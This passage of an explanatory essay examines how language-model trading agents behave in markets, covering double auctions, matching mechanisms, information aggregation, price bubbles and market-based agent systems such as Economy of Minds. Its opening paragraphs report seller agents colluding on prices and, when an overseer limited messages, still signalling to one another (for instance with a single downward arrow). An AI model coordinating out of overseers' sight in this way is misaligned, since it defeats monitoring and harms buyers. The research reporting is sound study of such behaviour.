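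Pressure from management had a larger effect on prices. When the chief executive sent a message threatening to decommission sellers who failed to maintain healthy margins, the average price rose to $96.26. The message also said that management was tracking the average price of their trades, so the sellers may have charged more out of obedience. Warning sellers that an overseer would read their messages brought the price down to $86.24. Even after the overseer limited messages to five characters, some sellers tried to coordinate, for instance by sending a single downward arrow.

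A forum post, *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, gives more explicit examples. Three buyers and three sellers played eight rounds with an optional chat channel, and sellers running on models from several developers proposed minimum prices or took turns at winning. Another language model judged the evidence of illegal conduct to be strong in 19% (Grok 3 Beta) to 75% (Grok 4) of games. These percentages deserve little weight because the judge sometimes condemned a buyer and a seller for agreeing on a price, which is a normal part of bargaining. The messages in which sellers urge each other not to undercut are better evidence of collusion.

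Struski and colleagues warn against inferring collusion from prices alone. In their market, where agents couldn't send messages, GPT-5.4 mini's average price was above the $2.00 equilibrium in all five rounds, while GPT-5.4's was below it in three. Agents that fail to converge on the equilibrium price will sometimes charge more than that without colluding. Researchers usually treat a price above equilibrium as something to explain because they assume that honest competitors would converge.

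A seller who cuts its price by one cent may simply want to be first in the queue while lowering its price as little as possible. Agrawal and colleagues treat such cuts as a possible signal between sellers who want to keep prices up. But sellers in the rebuilt version of Smith's market made them all the time, and buyers just as routinely raised their bids by one cent.

The warning applies less to comparisons between sessions with and without messages. A general failure to converge would affect both, so it can't explain why sellers coordinated more often when they could message each other. There is good evidence that these sellers try to collude when they can communicate, but little evidence that their attempts raise their profits.

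Sellers can also push prices up without agreeing to do so. Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026), in *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, had language-model agents trade electricity in repeated double auctions. The sellers increasingly exploited the fact that buyers who failed to get a deal would have to fall back on another option, presumably buying from the grid. Prices rose above the Nash equilibrium and hadn't settled by the end of the run.

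### When honesty is the best policy

In a double auction, a buyer who bids her full value may pay more than she had to, so she has to guess how far below it she can safely bid. The agents guess badly. Some allocation rules remove the need to guess. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested several of these rules in markets without prices, such as those that assign students to schools or job seekers to companies.

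One is deferred acceptance. Each job seeker submits a ranking of companies, and a computer applies to her first choice. Each company provisionally keeps its best applicant so far and rejects the others, whose applications then go to their next choices. Because no place is final until the process ends, a job seeker loses nothing by ranking an ambitious choice first. If that company rejects her, she can still displace a weaker candidate at her second choice. Ranking the companies in her true order of preference is best for her whatever the others do.

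People often don't see that lying about their preferences can't help them. In an earlier experiment with the same instructions, only about 55% ranked their options honestly. In comparable markets, agents running on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 95% of the time. Under a variation that can occasionally reward a lie, the rate of honest ranking was 87% for the agents and about 70% for people. When agents took turns choosing in random order, honesty was nearly universal.

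The agents often misreported their preferences in the Boston mechanism, a system once used for that city's public schools, and those who did tended to get better places. Each acceptance in this system is final immediately, so a student rejected by her first choice may find her second choice already full. The agents also misreported under a rule called top trading cycles, where lying brings no benefit. Gemini was honest there only about 70% to 90% of the time, so the agents don't always recognise when honesty is best.

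Hoshino and colleagues call a match stable if no job seeker and company would both prefer each other to their actual partners. With five agents on each side, deferred acceptance used the agents' honest rankings to produce a stable match in at least 86% of trials in every setting. When agents instead negotiated in ordinary language with randomly assigned partners, the figure never exceeded 60%. Letting them choose whom to talk to helped, and in a few settings they then did as well as deferred acceptance.

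The agents' success may come partly from text about the mechanism in their training data. Some named the mechanism or its best strategy in their reasoning, although the prompt had mentioned neither. Economists have written a great deal about deferred acceptance, and its best strategy is simply to be honest. A double auction has no equally simple strategy, because the best offer depends on what the other traders will do.

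This success is also not a close test of the Hayek hypothesis. A central computer collects everybody's full ranking, which is easy with five options and harder with thousands. The agents also knew one another's preferences, because Hoshino and colleagues wanted to make manipulation as tempting as possible. Under deferred acceptance, a job seeker should report the same ranking without that knowledge, since her honest ranking is best in either case. A double-auction trader has no equivalent strategy and must decide how long to hold out without knowing whether anyone will meet her price.

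## Can a market price reflect what no single trader knows?

In most of the auctions so far, each trader knew what the good was worth to her, and the market only had to get the units to the people who valued them most. A share in a mining company is different because its value depends on how much ore is in the ground, which is the same for every owner. One trader may have read a drilling report, while another knows that the mine next door has run dry. A good price for the share would combine what both traders know. Economists call this information aggregation.

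A market can allocate goods well without aggregating information well. Gode and Sunder's random bidders traded efficiently without learning anything from prices, but each knew its own value or cost. A trader who doesn't know what a good is worth to her has to infer it partly from what others are willing to pay.

### "Not x" and "not y"

Sunder had studied this problem with the economist Charles Plott a decade before his work with Gode. In a 1982 experiment, some traders knew a fact that determined what a security would pay, and trading spread that knowledge to the rest. This is the easier case, since the uninformed only have to follow people who know the answer. Plott and Sunder tested the harder case, in which no single trader knows the answer, in *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets* (1988).

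In an experiment described in a working paper by Plott and Sunder (1983), eight or twelve students traded certificates in a spoken double auction. Each certificate paid a dividend that depended on which of three states, x, y or z, held in that period. If the state was x, half the traders learned that it was not y and the other half learned that it was not z. The two clues identify x only when combined.

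In one market, a certificate paid any of the twelve traders 50 francs (the laboratory currency) in state x, 240 in state y and 490 in state z. The three states were equally likely. Suppose the state is x. A trader with the clue "not y" knows that a certificate will pay either 50 or 490, so its expected value to her is 270. For a trader with the clue "not z", it is 145. If everyone relies on her own clue, the price can reach 270 for a certificate that will pay 50. If everyone acts as though she knew all the clues, the price will be 50, a prediction economists call the rational expectations equilibrium.

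A trader with the clue "not y" could lower her estimate of the certificate's value from 270 to 50 by considering who would sell. Suppose she sees somebody sell at 200. If the state were z, the seller would have the clue "not x" or "not y", value the certificate at 365 or 270, and refuse 200. The seller must therefore have the clue "not z", which together with her own clue means that the state is x. This reasoning assumes that the seller gets the same dividends as she does. Traders didn't know one another's dividends, but they played for several periods and could learn what a low price usually meant.

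This reasoning fails when the same certificate pays traders different dividends. In another market, one group would receive 70, 160 or 300 francs in states x, y and z, and the other group 230, 90 or 60. A buyer who sees someone sell at a low price can't tell whether the seller has a discouraging clue or belongs to the group for which the certificate pays less.

The rational expectations prediction worked well when a single certificate paid everyone the same, but the market aggregated very little information when the certificate paid different people different amounts. Aggregation worked even with different dividends when Plott and Sunder replaced the single certificate with three, each paying out in only one state. In state x, half the traders know that the y certificate is worthless and half know that the z certificate is, so each group has a reason to sell one of them. Each clue therefore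 affects a different price, and only the x certificate should keep its value. Plott and Sunder suspected that aggregation depends on whether traders can tell why others are buying or selling.

So what a price can reveal depends partly on which contracts people can trade, even under the same auction rules. The positive results may also be less reliable than they look. In *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, Corgnet, Deck and colleagues failed to replicate the original finding. They think a rational expectations model is very unlikely to describe such markets better than one in which traders use only their own clues. They found robust aggregation after changing some features of the design, but concluded that it is "fragile" and should be expected only in limited circumstances.

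### Who pays for the clues?

Plott and Sunder handed out their clues for free, whereas a real trader has to spend time or money to get a drilling report. In 1980 Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed that this creates a paradox. Suppose a clue costs 20 francs and the price always reveals the state. A trader who buys no clue can infer the state from the price, so she trades as well as the others and saves 20 francs. If everyone reasons like this, nobody buys a clue and the price reveals nothing. That can't last either, because a single trader who bought a clue could then make a large profit.

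Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that prices can't reveal everything if information is costly. Some information has to stay hidden long enough for the people who paid for it to earn their money back. In their model, random changes in supply hide it, because a trader who sees the price rise can't be sure whether others have good news or the asset has become scarcer. This limits Hayek's argument more than it refutes it, since he never claimed that prices reveal everything. Their result also matters more for knowledge that somebody has to buy than for the local knowledge in Hayek's essay, which people mostly pick up in the course of their work.

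In practice, prices seem to reflect only part of what traders know. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) cites Page and Siemroth's analysis of 664 experimental markets, in which prices reflected almost all public information but less than half of traders' private information.

Prediction markets are the most direct attempt to use prices as forecasts. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents suggests a probability of about 70%. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) compared prices on the American exchange Kalshi with professional forecasts of official inflation and growth figures, and found the market at least about as accurate. Professional forecasts are a demanding benchmark, but matching them doesn't show that the price combined scattered clues, because traders can read those forecasts too and a few well-informed traders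 may account for most of the accuracy. Bossaerts and colleagues found that informed traders were a small minority in prediction markets, that only they earned the profits expected from being informed, and that markets with such traders forecast better. This is roughly what we would expect from Grossman and Stiglitz's argument.

Traders don't always correct a wrong price quickly. When Rasooly and Rozzi pushed prices up or down at random in 817 prediction markets, they could still detect the effect 60 days later.

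### When the highest bidder is the most mistaken

Suppose three people bid for a jar of coins that contains $10. They estimate its contents at $7, $10 and $13, which is right on average, and each bids a little less than her estimate. The person who estimated $13 wins and pays more than the jar contains. Economists call this the winner's curse. In an auction where each buyer knows what the good is worth to her, the highest bidder is usually the person who should get it. In the jar auction, winning is a sign that the bidder overestimated the contents, and she should have allowed for that by bidding much less.

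Glenn Harrison and John List tested whether experience protects people from this mistake, using dealers like those List had recruited at sports-card conventions. Dealers avoided the winner's curse when they bid in a familiar role, but often succumbed to it in an unfamiliar one. They seem to have learned what to do in their own trade without learning the general principle. This is a reason to be cautious about assuming that an agent that has traded well in one kind of market will do so in another.

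Prices can also be wrong when no information is hidden from traders. In 1988 Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams published experiments in which every trader knew the probabilities of the dividends an asset would pay in each period. With 15 periods and an average dividend of 24 cents, for example, the asset is worth $3.60 before the first period and 24 cents before the last. Any trader could work this out, but in 14 of 22 markets prices rose well above that value and then crashed. Bubbles were less common among experienced traders but still occurred.

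These markets were double auctions, which had done so well in Smith's earlier work. One important difference is that the earlier buyers couldn't resell what they bought. When resale is possible, it can make sense to pay $5 for something worth $3 if somebody else will pay $6 for it next period. Traders then have to predict what others will pay as well as the dividends.

### Do language models inflate bubbles?

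In a similar market, some language models were much steadier than people. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) gave each trader cash that earned 5% interest per period and shares that paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability. After 30 periods, they redeemed each share for 14. A share was worth 14 throughout, because its average dividend of 0.7 is 5% of 14. Each of six models traded in three markets with 20 copies of itself, and people traded in 19 markets.

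In markets of Claude 3.5 Sonnet traders, the price typically differed from 14 by about 0.7, measured as root mean squared error. The error was about 5 for GPT-3.5, the worst of the six models, and about 21 for the average price in the human markets. Grok-2 produced a small bubble and crash. Gemini 1.5 Pro traded well below 14 for much of the time, which no human market did. When all six models traded together, prices stayed close to 14 in two markets and formed a visible bubble in the third.

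These models are now old, and Henning and colleagues based their broad conclusion, that language models trade in a "textbook-rational" way, on a small number of markets. Other experiments suggest that the conclusion depends on both the model and the market. In two of them, agents only forecast the price, and a formula computes the actual price from their forecasts. The agents don't make bids or asks or look for trading partners, so these two experiments test expectations more than trading.

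del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, used two formulas that both have an equilibrium price of 60. Apart from a little random noise, they are

price = (20/21) × (average forecast + 3)

price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast)

If six agents forecast 80 on average, the first formula gives a price of 79, so their mistaken forecast looks nearly right. The formula works like a stock market, where people buy because they expect the price to rise. The second formula gives 41, so the mistake is obvious at once. It works like a crop market, where farmers who expect a high price plant too much.

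People reached equilibrium within about ten periods under the second formula, GPT-4 took 10 to 15, and GPT-3.5 took about 25. Under the first, GPT-4 settled slightly above 60, while GPT-3.5 went through long swings and took much longer than people to reverse them. To converge, GPT-4 needed to see its reasoning from at least the last three periods, and it failed under both formulas when it saw only the last one. The written reasoning didn't always match the forecasts. One bubble stopped growing when a GPT-3.5 agent cut its forecast by 2.5 while writing that it expected the price to keep rising.

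Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models using the first formula without the noise, and had agents forecast two periods ahead instead of one. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value of 60, for at least three periods. People had produced bubbles in five of six such markets. Four models, including OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini, produced one every time, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B did so in 40% of its markets. The other ten never did, but only three of them kept the price at or very close to 60. The smaller Qwen3-14B always produced bubbles with its reasoning mode on and never with it off, apparently because it extrapolated trends more aggressively when reasoning.

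Markets that mixed models were less predictable. In one design, each of the six agents ran on a different model, and only two of these models produced bubbles when they traded solely with copies of themselves. Bubbles still appeared in about half of the 50 mixed runs, sometimes after a long calm period.

When Gemini 3 Flash traded with five copies of Qwen3-14B, it started by forecasting the fundamental value of 60, as it always did when trading with copies of itself. It then noticed that the others were following the trend, began to predict their forecasts and followed the trend too. It earned more than they did and made the price swings sharper. GPT-5 Mini, in Gemini's place, also stopped forecasting 60, but it was more cautious, earned less and calmed the market somewhat. Agents in this experiment earn money by predicting the price, even if it is far from the fundamental value. Gemini's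 knowledge of that value therefore stopped influencing the market once acting on it became unprofitable, which shows that a price can fail to reflect even what one of the traders knows.

### Giving language models separate clues

Galanis tests information aggregation, which the three experiments above do not, because their agents all had the same information about the asset's value. In Galanis, three agents trade a contract that pays £1 if a company's profits exceed a target. Whether they do depends on three facts about the company's sales in different countries, each equally likely to be Yes or No. The agents know the rule that determines from these facts whether the target is exceeded, and they know who has which clue about the facts.

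They trade one after another with a computer that always offers a price. After it has sold *a* Yes shares and *b* No shares, the price of a Yes share is

e^(0.01*a*) / (e^(0.01*a*) + e^(0.01*b*))

The price is 0.50 when *a* and *b* are equal, and buying 110 Yes shares raises it to 0.75. An agent who thinks the chance of Yes is 75% should stop there, since every further share would cost more than she thinks it is worth. If agents maximise their profit on each trade, the price matches the last trader's estimate of the chance of Yes. Nobody can miss a trade by holding out for a better price, so this market removes the main problem that language models had in double auctions.

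Suppose the contract pays if at least two of the three facts are Yes, and all three are Yes. The first agent knows only that her fact is Yes, which makes the chance of a payout 75%, so she moves the price to 0.75. If her fact had been No, she would have moved it to 0.25. The second agent can therefore infer from the price that her fact is Yes. Since his is also Yes, he moves the price to 1.

In the hardest version, the contract pays if exactly two of three facts are Yes, and each of three agents knows all but one of the facts, with a different fact hidden from each. Call the facts A, B and C, and suppose all three are Yes, so the right price is 0. The first agent sees that B and C are Yes but doesn't know A, so she sets the price at 0.50. If B and C had both been No, she would have set it at 0, so everyone can now rule that out. The second agent sees that A and C are Yes and leaves the price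 at 0.50. If C had been No, he would have known that B was Yes and moved the price to 1 or 0, depending on A. The third agent knows A and B, and has to infer from the unchanged price that C is also Yes.

Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026 with eight models, most of them small, and 576 in April with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how often the final price was within 0.10 of the truth.

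| The contract pays if | The facts | Each agent knows | Four strongest January teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least two facts are Yes | All Yes | One fact | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| All three are Yes | Third is No | One fact | 86.8% | 100% |
| All three are Yes | All Yes | One fact | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Exactly two are Yes | All Yes | Two facts | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The perfect score is weak evidence of aggregation, because the third agent's own clue is enough to determine the answer in that version. The 80.6% is better evidence, because no agent in that version could have known the answer from her own clue. When the price had to combine all three clues, the April models succeeded only about half the time. In the hardest version they did no better than the January models, but only 10% of their markets ended close to the wrong answer, compared with 30% for all the January teams. Two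 thirds of the April models' markets ended near 0.50.

Each version used only one combination of facts, which makes some of the successes hard to interpret. The weakest January teams drifted towards a price of about 0.75 in both of the last two versions, although the answer was Yes in one and No in the other, so they came closer to the truth in one version without combining any clues. Running every version with all eight combinations would show whether the price follows the clues.

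In half the markets, agents could post public comments. Three honest comments would have been enough to work out the answer, but allowing comments made no detectable difference to accuracy. Agents had a reason to withhold their clues, since a clue is worth more while nobody else has it, and they wrote about twice as much in their private notes as in public. But an agent loses nothing by sharing its clue after its last trade, and the first two agents didn't become noticeably more open at that point. Running markets for longer or telling agents what had happened in earlier ones didn't improve accuracy either.

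The computer in this market is set up to lose money to well-informed traders, so whoever runs the market pays for the information. This is one way around the Grossman-Stiglitz paradox. Agents would have gained £25 each on average if prices had reached their correct values, but in the January markets they lost £46 each.

Galanis compares the agents with people in other experiments, who also rarely manage more than about two steps of reasoning about what others know. The hardest version is a disguised form of a well-known logic puzzle in which people can see every hat but their own. The January models could describe the puzzle fairly accurately when asked, but none seems to have recognised it while trading.

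This is the best available test of whether language-model agents can aggregate information, but it isn't yet a good test of the double auction, because it has only three traders, who take turns trading with a computer that has no information about the facts. Nobody appears to have repeated Plott and Sunder's experiment with a dozen language-model agents bidding against each other and holding clues such as "not x" and "not y". Repeating the version with different dividends and a single certificate would be especially informative, because even people learned very little from the price in that version.

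## Can programs that trade with one another solve a problem none can solve alone?

Groups of trading programs have solved puzzles that no member could solve alone. It is less clear whether they do better than one program without the members' limits. Within these systems, the programs buy and sell the right to take the next step on a problem. Computer scientists have tried this since the 1980s, first with simple rules and most recently with language-model agents in *Economy of Minds*.

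### Paying whoever came before

When a chess player wins after 40 moves, it is hard to tell which moves deserve the credit. Any program that learns only from its final success or failure faces the same problem, which computer scientists call credit assignment. John Holland's solution was a procedure called the bucket brigade, which Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2001) describe in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*.

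Holland's system is a collection of simple rules, each with a condition and an action. Rules whose conditions match the current situation bid for the chance to act. The highest bidders pay their bids to the rules that acted just before them. When an action earns a reward, the rules active at that moment collect it. The system replaces bankrupt rules with new ones.

Suppose three agents have to answer a question about a company's sales. The first bids 2 for the chance to find the right report, the second bids 5 to extract the figures, and the third bids 8 to calculate the answer. A correct answer earns 10.

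| Agent's step | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the report | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Extracts the figures | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Calculates the answer | 8 | 10 | 2 |

The first agent makes a profit without receiving the reward, because its work was worth 5 to the next agent. If it had fetched a useless report, perhaps nobody would have bid, and it would have lost 2. The profits add up to 8, which is the reward of 10 minus the 2 that the first agent paid the system for the right to start.

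Profits also attract competitors. If a new agent that is equally good at extracting figures bids 6, it takes over the second step and earns 2, while the first agent's profit rises to 4. With enough competition, every bid approaches 10 and the profits nearly disappear. Each agent can then learn from the price what the problem will be worth once it has done its part. It doesn't need to know how the others will finish the job, much as Hayek's tin users don't need to know why tin has become scarce.

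### Why agents must own what they sell

Holland's systems never linked many rules into long solutions. Eric Baum, a computer scientist at the NEC Research Institute, thought their economics were the cause. In the 1990s he built a system called Hayek. Baum writes in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* that its prices come to estimate future reward, select the agent with the highest estimate to act next, and admit a newcomer only if it is expected to do better than its direct competitors.

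*Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a later version. Each agent is a small program with some money. In every auction, it estimates how much the puzzle would be worth after its move, and bids that amount or all its money, whichever is less. The winner pays the previous winner and owns the whole puzzle until selling it. An agent with enough money creates a mutated copy of itself, gives the copy some starting money, and takes a share of the copy's profit, typically a tenth. The system removes any agent whose money falls below its starting amount.

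Baum and Durdanovic required that everything be owned by some agent, that all trades be voluntary, and that money be conserved, so that whatever one agent pays, another receives. If a seller instead received 6 whenever a buyer paid 5, one agent could lift a block, another could put it back, and they could sell the puzzle to each other indefinitely. Each would earn 1 per sale without solving anything. When money is conserved, one agent's gain from the other is the other's loss, so the pair can profit only by bringing in money from outside. When Baum and Durdanovic broke conservation of money in various ways, the agents always learned to exploit the free money instead of solving hard problems.

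Property rights prevent a different kind of cheating. In Holland's systems many rules are active together, and they usually share the reward. If two rules are active when a reward of 10 arrives, each might receive 5, even if one of them did nothing useful or got in the way. A rule can therefore profit just by being active at the end. Under property rights, a single owner collects the whole reward. An agent has to buy the puzzle to become its owner, and a useless agent can't recover the price.

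An owner must also be able to refuse a sale. In Hayek, it can do this by outbidding everyone else, which costs it nothing because it pays itself. In one set of runs, Baum and Durdanovic drew the winner at random, with better odds for higher bids, so an owner could lose the puzzle even if it bid the most. In these runs, the programs never solved puzzles with more than six blocks.

The full system did far better on the same puzzle, Blocks World, in which the agents have to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving one block at a time among three other stacks. Starting from random code, the economy learned to solve almost all random examples with stacks of 200 blocks. Other learning methods managed stacks of eight at most, even on an easier version of the task and with a hand-written function that counted how many blocks were already right. The economy also learned to unscramble about half of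 a Rubik's cube and solved 15 puzzles from the commercial game Rush Hour. The right rules can therefore matter a great deal even when the agents start as random code.

### Trouble repeating the result

Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber tried to rebuild the most recent Hayek machine and found it "rather difficult to reproduce". When they put in five agents that Baum and Durdanovic had reported as a complete solution to Blocks World, the system reached stacks of 30 blocks within 1,000 attempts. Letting agents have children, even without mutations, made progress much slower. They suspected that the children disrupted a working team because the bidding rule made newcomers win every auction. When the system had to find a solution by itself, it usually got stuck at stacks of about five blocks.

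They had changed some details, such as using a fixed reward of 100 whatever the size of the puzzle, so this is not a conclusive refutation. But it suggests that conserved money and property rights are not enough to make such a market stable.

They had more success with a small maze. Two positions in it look identical to the agents, but reaching the food requires going east from one and west from the other. The agents shared one bit of memory, which could be 0 or 1. After about 1,000 attempts, some agents had learned to set the bit according to where the journey had started, and others had learned to read it at the confusing positions. No agent could reach the food alone, since each could perform only one action. The population had grown to 1,000 or more, but only eight agents remained at the end, and all their bids had converged to the reward of 100.

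In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Chang, Kaushik and colleagues returned to the idea with neural networks as bidders. In Holland's auctions, the winner pays its own bid, so it has a reason to bid less than the step is worth. Chang and colleagues used a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A winner can't lower the price it pays by bidding less, so an agent that knows the value of winning does best to bid exactly that.

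The problem is that the seller's income depends on the next auction, where the highest and second-highest bids may differ. Suppose one agent values winning at 1 and bids 100, while another values it at 2 and bids 0. The first wins and pays the second-highest bid, which is 0. The second would have to pay 100 to displace it, so neither has a reason to change its bid. If the seller receives the full 100, the system has created money, and agents at earlier steps will overvalue moves that lead to this state. The resale bubbles in Smith's asset markets had a similar cause.

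Chang and colleagues solve this by including at least two copies of every agent. If both copies bid their true value, the two highest bids are equal, and the buyer pays what the seller receives. They prove that it is then a Nash equilibrium for every agent to bid the total reward it can expect if it acts now and the group plays optimally afterwards. These bids lead the group to the best solution, but the proof doesn't guarantee that agents that are still learning will reach this equilibrium.

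In a test with six positions in a row and a reward only at the far end, groups without copies failed to find the best policy. Groups with copies learned fastest when the seller received exactly what the buyer paid, which supports Baum's rule about conserved money. In another test, the agents chose among skills such as opening a door and walking to a coloured goal. When the rewarded goal changed, they adapted faster than a single learner with the same skills. These were small problems, and a person had supplied the skills in advance, so the results are weak evidence of whether such markets can handle harder work.

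### An economy of prompts

*Economy of Minds* replaces Baum's small programs with language-model agents. Each agent has a fixed bid, a sum of money and two prompts, one describing when it should wake up and the other what it should do. All the agents in an experiment run on the same model, whose parameters never change, so the group can improve only through changes to the prompts and the mix of agents.

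At each step, every agent checks whether its wake-up condition applies. Among those that wake, the highest bidder acts and pays the previous winner, as in the bucket brigade. The last agent to act collects the reward for the outcome.

The system sets each agent's bid once and then freezes it, although the Kempner Institute describes agents as estimating how well suited they are to a step and bidding accordingly. When a newcomer first wakes up, the system gives it a bid slightly above the highest competing bid, so it wins that auction and gets at least one trial. Suppose a newcomer enters at the second step of the earlier example with a bid of 5.10. If its work leads the third agent to act and pay 8, the newcomer earns 2.90 and keeps winning that step, replacing the old agent that bid 5. If no agent wakes up after the newcomer acts, the newcomer loses 5.10.

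Every so often, all agents pay rent, which gradually bankrupts those that never get work. The system removes bankrupt agents and creates new ones, either by varying the prompts of the richest agent or by rewriting those of a failed or poor agent to fix its mistakes. If an agent goes bankrupt during a training task, the system removes it, restores the others to their state before the task, and reruns the task.

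Because bids are fixed, the quality of an agent's work affects prices only by changing which agent wakes up next. If the first agent fetches last year's report and the second wakes up anyway, the first still collects 5. If the third agent also misses the mistake, it pays 8 and receives nothing when the answer turns out to be wrong. Over many tasks, agents that wake up for bad work should go bankrupt, while more careful ones survive. Baum's agents could react sooner because they computed a new bid for each state of the puzzle.

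*Economy of Minds* proves that the highest surviving bid approaches the step's value, apart from the small margin that newcomers add. The proof requires that the same situation recur indefinitely with stable payoffs and that good newcomers keep arriving. The mathematics experiment had 100 training problems and the finance experiment had 30, so the proof gives little assurance about their bids.

### How much better than one agent?

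The experiments cover five tasks, and each agent in the group is "partial", meaning it lacks something it needs to do the whole task alone. In finance, each agent has only one of four research tools, and in mathematics, each may write only a short passage. The natural comparison is with a "complete" agent that runs on the same model without these restrictions. Beating a partial agent is easy, since each was set up to be unable to finish alone.

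The table below compares the group with a complete agent. In the last three rows, the main rival was a system built from complete agents, so the table compares the group with that system instead. Higher percentages are better, but for chip design and data transfer, lower numbers are better.

| Task | Complete agents | Group's average | Group's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (Llama-3.1-8B) | 51.9% | 43.9% | 57.0% |
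| Financial research | 45.0% | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Scientific research | 1.8% average, 5.0% best | 8.5% | 20.0% |
| Chip design | 43.1 | 39.3 | not reported |
| Data transfer cost | 930 | 673 | 657 |

The mathematics result is the most prominent. The project's website reports an improvement from 15.9% to 57.0%, and the Kempner Institute's article compares the 57% with the single agent's 51.9%. The main results in *Economy of Minds* show the same comparison, with 3.36 in brackets after the 57.0. The 3.36 looks like a standard deviation, which would suggest that 57.0 is an average. But the section on ablations, which are tests that change or remove one part of a system, gives 57.0% as the group's best run and 43.9% as its mean. If so, the group scored 8 points lower on average than the single agent.

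The mean may understate the group's ability. For the scientific task, the averages and best scores cover checkpoints, which are versions of the group saved during training. If the mathematics scores also cover checkpoints, the 43.9% mean includes early versions that had hardly learned anything, and the 57.0% best score may describe a well-trained group. A plot of the training run does end at about 57%. But picking the best of several versions by their test scores makes a system look better than it is. It would be fairer to choose a version using other problems and then test it once.

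An overall score of 57% is only just compatible with the scores by difficulty. The trained group solved roughly 55–70% of problems at each of the three easiest levels and about 20% at the hardest. If all five levels counted equally, the group would have to average about 66% on the four easier levels to score 57% overall, which is near the top of the 55–70% range.

The 51.9% is also an officially reported score for the model, but a fair comparison would run the single agent under the same conditions as the group. With a second model, Gemma-2-9B, the group scored 45.1%, compared with a reported 44.3% for the single agent. This 0.8-point gap is much smaller than the 4.12 in brackets after the group's score. The group clearly improved on its poor start of 15.9%, since even 43.9% is far higher, but the claim that it beats a complete agent at mathematics is not well supported.

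In finance, the group outperformed the single agent even on average, but the test had only 20 tasks. The group's headline score of 60% corresponds to 12 tasks, compared with 9 for the single agent. A debate among partial agents who talked without trading solved 10, as did GEA, in which complete agents share experience and improve over time. The group's average of 52.5% is only half a task above those two methods.

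The scientific test also had 20 questions. The advertised rise from 5% to 20% compares GEA's best checkpoint, which answered one question correctly, with the group's best checkpoint, which answered four. The group also had the higher average, 8.5% against 1.8%. Both systems ran on Gemini 3 Flash and got nearly every question wrong, so a longer test could easily change the result.

The chip-design task was to arrange the calculations of an image-recognition network on a chip to minimise energy use multiplied by running time. According to the website, the group scored 39.3, compared with 80.2 for DOSA, a specialised search method that uses no language model. A complete agent running on the same model scored 43.1, so about nine tenths of the improvement over DOSA came from using a language-model agent. The group's score was about 9% lower than that agent's. The group often settled on an arrangement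 that engineers already knew to be effective. This arrangement wasn't in the prompts, but it may have been in the language model's training data.

The strongest result is on a task where agents had to improve a program that sends data between cloud providers. The starting program cost about 1,035. OpenEvolve, a system in which a single coding agent repeatedly rewrites a program, reduced this to 930, while the group averaged 673 over three attempts. Because 673 is an average, the group's advantage doesn't depend on choosing its best attempt. Both methods used GPT-5 mini. The group had 30 episodes and OpenEvolve had 300 iterations, but these aren't directly comparable, because an episode could involve more than 20 steps by different agents.

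None of the comparisons with a single agent holds total computation equal. A group that calls a model at every step, after asking every agent whether to wake up, may use much more computation than one agent answering once. Zhenting Qi, the lead researcher, told the Kempner Institute that his team plans to compare a better-trained model, a single model with more computation per problem, and a larger group, all with equal computing budgets. Until those comparisons are done, it is hard to know whether dividing the work is a good use of computation.

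### What does the market contribute?

The ablations in finance suggest that replacing agents mattered more than auctioning the steps. The full system averaged 52.5%, compared with 48.0% without auctions, 33.5% without copying successful agents, and 26.0% without creating new agents from failures. The auction is the part closest to Hayek's argument, and removing it lowered the average by less than one task out of 20.

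In the mathematics experiments, multiplying the rent by ten, or making the reward much smaller or larger, lowered the average score from 43.9% to between 39.0% and 41.8%. The best scores for these versions were between 44% and 47%, below the single agent's 51.9%. Training on hard problems first also left the group at about 47%. So even if the 57% figure is right, it seems to depend on favourable settings and a favourable order of problems, much like the earlier machines, which needed a lot of tuning.

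Much of the improvement is visible in the prompts. In the scientific task, one type of agent reasons and another checks its work. At first the reasoning agent had only general instructions, such as keeping track of signs and units. After several generations, its prompt also included instructions to count equations and unknowns, look for symmetries, and substitute its result back into the original equations. Descendants of this one agent accounted for nine of the group's eleven successes in training.

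These prompts also changed how the agents divided the work. An early success on a physics problem took ten steps by five types of agent, including three rounds of checking. A later problem about purifying proteins took only three steps, because the reasoning agent now did most of the checking and the separate checkers weren't activated. Another later problem took ten steps, so the group could still use a longer routine. But part of what it learned was to concentrate more ability in one agent, and a complete agent could presumably use the improved prompt too.

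In finance, the researchers also added a complete agent, one with all four tools, to see whether it would take over the market. Its descendants multiplied briefly around the eleventh and twelfth tasks, but the group soon had only one complete agent again, while some types of specialist grew to between five and eight members. *Economy of Minds* attributes this to the complete agent's prompt, which had filled up with general cautions while the specialists' prompts became more precise. That explanation is plausible, but the number of descendants an agent has doesn't show how much it contributed. This agent also had limited ability to begin with, since a complete agent working alone solved only 45% of the tasks.

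### How decentralised is it?

In one sense, *Economy of Minds* is about as decentralised as a double auction. No controller decides who should take each step, and the auction compares bids without information about what each agent can do. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues allow a central mechanism like this auction in their version of the Hayek hypothesis.

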